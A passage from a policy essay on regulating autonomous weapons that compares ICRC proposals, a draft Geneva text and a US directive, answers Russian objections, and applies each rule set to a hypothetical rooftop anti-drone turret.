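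Software that recognises propane tanks can't make that assessment. An object's use can change from day to day. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians, and looks the same in both cases. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. That rule would have prohibited using the Molniya to search for propane tanks at a petrol station, regardless of who filled up there. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text included the rule, but it was gone before the final session.

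The ICRC gives several reasons for banning weapons that target people. A wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target, and it is hard to imagine software recognising this reliably in real combat. The weapons could also spread to police forces and criminals. The ban would prevent cases like Ukraine's "Terminator" test near Bakhmut, where the rule was to kill everything in an area.

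### Objections and replies

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Austria answered that national interpretations would multiply and undermine the law. Austria has the better argument, because existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but sets no time limit that an engineer could program. An army that checks every target and an army that checks none can both sincerely claim to follow it.

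Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. They might, if they were more accurate than artillery or a frightened pilot. In that case, a careful manufacturer would have little trouble showing that its weapons were predictable and reliable, but negotiators in Geneva dropped the requirement to do so.

A more serious objection is that a person couldn't approve every shot fast enough to stop a salvo of missiles, so a rule requiring approval would leave a city open to attack. The ICRC's limits don't require that approval. An automatic defence could still shoot down missiles, because they are military objectives by nature, but the limits would restrict the same defence if it fired at trucks or people.

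The limit on use near civilians is the hardest to justify. Because cities are full of civilians, a strict version would ban autonomous weapons there, including the automatic defences that protect residents, and an attacker who ignored the rule would gain from it. The limit makes much more sense for attack than for defence. An attacker can choose not to send a searching drone into a crowded street, but a missile already falling on that street will do harm whether or not the defence fires. A workable treaty would probably have to treat attack and defence differently.

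It is reasonable to worry that rivals will cheat, because an autonomy setting is almost impossible to see from outside. But many of the limits are worth having even if the enemy ignores them. A turret that stops firing at the edge of its sector is less likely to hit a neighbouring friendly battalion. Similarly, rules for encounters between uncrewed craft can help a side that adopts them alone.

### One turret under both sets of rules

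Suppose the US Army puts a machine-gun turret on the roof of a base in a foreign city. A camera and a small radar detect drones within a kilometre. In automatic mode, the turret fires without waiting for the operator, who watches and can stop it. The software could also be set to recognise people or to fire back at an enemy gun.

| What the turret does | US directive | Geneva text | ICRC proposal |
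|---|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each shot | No senior review if it has no automatic mode | Still autonomous if it is capable of firing alone | Mostly outside the proposal |
| Fires at drones automatically | No senior review | Human control required, but in no fixed form | Allowed against military drones, within strict limits |
| Fires back at guns automatically | Senior review probably needed | The same | Allowed by type of target, doubtful in a city |
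| Fires at people automatically | Senior review needed | Not banned as such | Banned |

The second row describes the most likely use. The turret is exempt from the senior review because it defends a base with people in it, under human supervision, and selects only objects as targets. The Army would still have to test it in realistic surroundings, which should mean a city with police drones, birds and balloons in the air. The directive's limits on time and area would also apply. A careful commander would implement them by setting a sector, a maximum range and a fixed period of automatic fire, which an operator would have to renew when it expired.

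The Geneva text probably covers the turret, because coverage depends on what a weapon can do, and a machine gun that fires at a drone can kill someone in a flat behind it. But the text adds little, because it is not binding and an operator at a screen would satisfy most readings of "control".

Under the ICRC's proposal, the turret might have trouble with ordinary quadcopters. A purpose-built attack drone is a military objective by nature, but a shop-bought quadcopter filming the base is one only by use, and it may be identical to a wedding photographer's. The turret would have to leave it to the operator. That is inconvenient, but there is usually time for a person to look at a drone that is only filming. A quadcopter carrying a grenade would be easier to class as military by nature.

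Bullets that miss are a problem under any of these rules. On the night in the earlier table, a turret on *weapons tight* would fire at about 31 objects in bursts of 24 bullets, or roughly 750 bullets in total. Most of those that miss would land in the city, possibly kilometres away. Both the law of war and the directive require commanders to take this into account. They could restrict the turret to firing over a river or choose ammunition that breaks up in the air. They could also put it on a lower roof so that it fires upwards more steeply, although the bullets would still fall somewhere.

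The directive and the Geneva text differ most on friendly fire. The law of war protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, but hardly addresses an army that hits its own soldiers by mistake. The Geneva text is limited to that law, so it offers almost no protection to an American pilot's drone flying past the turret. The directive covers such a case as an unintended engagement. In practice, the drone's safety would depend mainly on the weapons control order that night and on whether anyone had told the turret's operator about the flight.
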